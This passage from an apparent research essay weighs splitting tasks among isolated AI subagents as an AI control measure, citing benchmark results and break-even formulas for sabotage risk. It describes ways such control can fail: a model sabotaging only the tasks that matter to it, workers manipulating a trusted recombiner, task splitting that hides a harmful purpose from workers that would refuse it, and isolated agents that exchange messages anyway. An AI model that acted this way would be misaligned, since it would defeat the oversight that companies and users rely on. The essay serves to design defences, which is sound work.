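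The same split raised the score of the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1 to 36.1 and did practically nothing for GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6. In the paper's model, the chance that a series of fresh workers gets everything right is

exp(−L × g)

where *L* is the number of steps and *g* is the rate at which a worker fails even with a short context. With 20 steps and a failure rate of 0.01, the chance is about 82%. With a failure rate of 0.2 it is about 2%, and no arrangement of contexts can fix that. A good split therefore helps most when the workers are already good at the pieces. This suits AI control fairly well, because the models people have most reason to worry about are also the capable ones.

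The amount of information that workers must pass to each other also matters. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) divides a simulated household task between an explorer, which may look around but not move anything, and an executor, which moves the objects. The explorer's report needs only the name and location of each object, such as an egg on a particular countertop. In an online shopping task, by contrast, the report has to summarise candidate products with their prices and options. A report as short as the egg's location loses little in the handover, which preserves accuracy. It also makes isolation easier to enforce, because a program can check that the report contains only an object and a place.

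Most jobs are harder to divide than fetching an egg. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had agents build a server for running a language model and scored the server by its income per hour of GPU time. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol used subagents when doing so was optional. When they had to hand out at least five tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09.

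GPT-6.1 Sol gave its subagents small patches to write and no access to the GPUs, so every experiment had to go through the main agent. The main agent spent about 28% of its tool calls on coordination and completed 8 full-length test runs, compared with 21 when it worked alone. It earned its income by rebuilding the server's engine when working alone, but kept its original design when it had subagents. These may be single runs, so chance could explain some of the difference. Still, it is discouraging that small tasks and few permissions, which are what AI control would impose, coincided with such a large loss.

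### Smaller pieces and stricter isolation

Splitting a task into tiny pieces may improve safety by narrowing what each model sees, but the evidence that it preserves accuracy is weak outside MAKER's puzzle. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the work on recursive language models with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex tasks, but a second level lowered it, and in one comparison the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Yuan and colleagues found something similar on everyday tasks. SAIGE scored 71.8 when subagents couldn't start further subagents, 66.4 with a second level and 63.2 with a third.

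Zhang and colleagues got better results with GPT-5. On OOLONG-Pairs, the benchmark about pairs of entries in a list, its score rose from 58.0 with one level of calls to 65.5 with two and 76.0 with three, at nearly the same cost. On the original OOLONG, which Wang also used, a second level made almost no difference. Perhaps deeper splitting helps on OOLONG-Pairs because every pair needs the same treatment, whereas everyday jobs are all different.

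Stricter isolation has its own price, and SAIGE gives a rough idea of how high it is. SAIGE normally lets subagents look up one another's results and decides where to cut a task as the work proceeds. A trusted process would probably restrict the lookups, and a person who plans a job in advance would have to fix the cuts. Yuan and colleagues tried each change separately with DeepSeek:

| Version of SAIGE | Everyday tasks | Research tasks |
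|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.8 | 55.2 |
| Cuts fixed before the work starts | 68.9 | 55.0 |
| No lookups | 66.2 | 53.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 53.6 | 51.5 |

Both restricted versions still beat the single agent, so there seems to be some room for stricter isolation in this kind of work. Removing lookups also increased input tokens by 28% on the everyday tasks and 47% on the research tasks. But these subagents started with their parent's history, and taking that away would presumably have bigger drawbacks.

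### Weighing the gain against the loss

The experiment with isolated subquestions is the easiest to weigh, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured the gain and the loss on the same scale. If *q* is the share of questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, isolation and ordinary reasoning do equally well when

86.0 − 21.3q = 81.8 − 9.2q

This gives a *q* of about 0.35, so a company that cared only about the number of right answers should isolate the subquestions only if users suggest a wrong answer more than about a third of the time.

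In a quiz, every wrong answer costs the same. An act of sabotage may cost far more than a failed task, so the calculation for AI control has to include the size of the harm. Splitting pays when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > W + C

Here p₀ is the chance of harm per task without splitting, p₁ is the chance with splitting, *H* is the size of the harm, *W* is the value of the work lost per task, and *C* is the added cost per task.

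On Terminal Bench, the DeepSeek agent completed 5.2 fewer tasks per hundred when TDAG split the work. Nobody knows the chance of harm in such work, but suppose, for illustration, that splitting lowers it from 0.2% to 0.1% per task. Over a hundred tasks, the company would lose 5.2 completed tasks and avoid an average of 0.1 harmful incidents. Before token costs, splitting is worthwhile only if an incident is at least as bad as losing about 52 completed tasks. If the input tokens for an unsplit task cost a tenth of what a completed task is worth, TDAG's 14% extra input raises the break-even figure from 52 to 66.

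The answer depends heavily on how many tasks are lost. SAIGE lost only 1.2 tasks per hundred, which lowers the figure from 52 to 12. But SAIGE probably wouldn't reduce harm by the same amount, because its subagents see much more.

Even the measured losses are uncertain. The published scores are consistent with 249 attempts, three at each of 83 tasks. If so, TDAG completed 13 fewer attempts than the single agent, and SAIGE completed three fewer. Chance could account for much of a difference that small. The direction of the difference is more reliable, since every method that split the work scored below the single agent with both models.

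The invented number matters as much as the measured one. If splitting the work prevented a tenth as much harm, an incident would have to be ten times as bad to justify it. The calculation should also count only harm that a company's other safeguards would have missed. If a reviewer already catches most bad payments, splitting the work can prevent only some of the rest.

An average chance per task can mislead as well, because a model with its own aims might cause harm only on the tasks that matter to it. A company should therefore do this calculation separately for its payment system and its internal scripts, and it shouldn't estimate p₀ from a long record of good behaviour.

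Splitting might also make each incident smaller without making incidents rarer. A worker that can alter one payment may be just as likely to cheat as one that can alter all of them. In the example, halving the damage from each incident would help as much as halving the chance of one, so the threshold, measured by the harm an incident would have done before the split, would still be 52 tasks' worth.

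Designing a split takes expert time, and the amount per run depends mostly on how often the company can use the split. If an expert spends 40 hours designing a split for a job that will run 10,000 times, the design adds about 14 seconds of the expert's time to each run. For a job that will run once, it adds all 40 hours, and the expert could perhaps have done the job in that time.

### Where trust moves

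When workers see less, a company doesn't have to trust them as much, but it has to put more trust in the decomposer, the recombination step and the barrier between workers.

The decomposer's mistakes are hard to catch later because a worker can follow a bad instruction perfectly, as with the shipping charge in the invoice example. Yuan and colleagues also found signs that cutting in the wrong place does more damage than missing a good place to cut. Across their runs, scores relative to token use rose more strongly with the share of predicted cuts that were real than with the share of real cuts that the system found. A subagent on the wrong side of a false cut may wait for information that never arrives. A weak decomposer would therefore do better to leave a piece whole when it is unsure about a cut, but it will often be unsure, and each piece left whole shows more to the untrusted model.

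Splitting a task can also hide its harmful purpose from a worker that would have refused it, as Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) illustrates. A capable model's refusals are one safeguard against misuse. If the workers can't tell what they are working on, whoever controls the decomposer has to judge for all of them whether the task is harmful.

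Whoever recombines the results sees much of what the split concealed. If an untrusted model does this step, the final output may be unsafe even if the workers are honest. A weaker trusted model is safer in that respect, but a worker that returns prose can try to manipulate it. A fixed program can't be persuaded, but it can combine only the kinds of answers its designers planned for.

The barrier is the software that opens fresh contexts, stores results and controls what one worker's output may contribute to another's instructions. Engineers can test this software more easily than they can test a model's intentions. But 100 workers make 4,950 pairs that must not communicate, and the workers usually share storage and other services. In July 2026, some 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent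 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Such a failure can affect every worker at once, so the break-even calculation should allow for it. If there is a 20% chance that the barrier doesn't work, and a failed barrier leaves the chance of harm as it was before the split, the expected reduction in that chance drops from 0.1 to 0.08 percentage points. For the split to break even, an incident would then have to be as bad as losing 65 completed tasks rather than 52. The true figure could be higher, because a company that believes its workers are isolated may have stopped checking their work in other ways.
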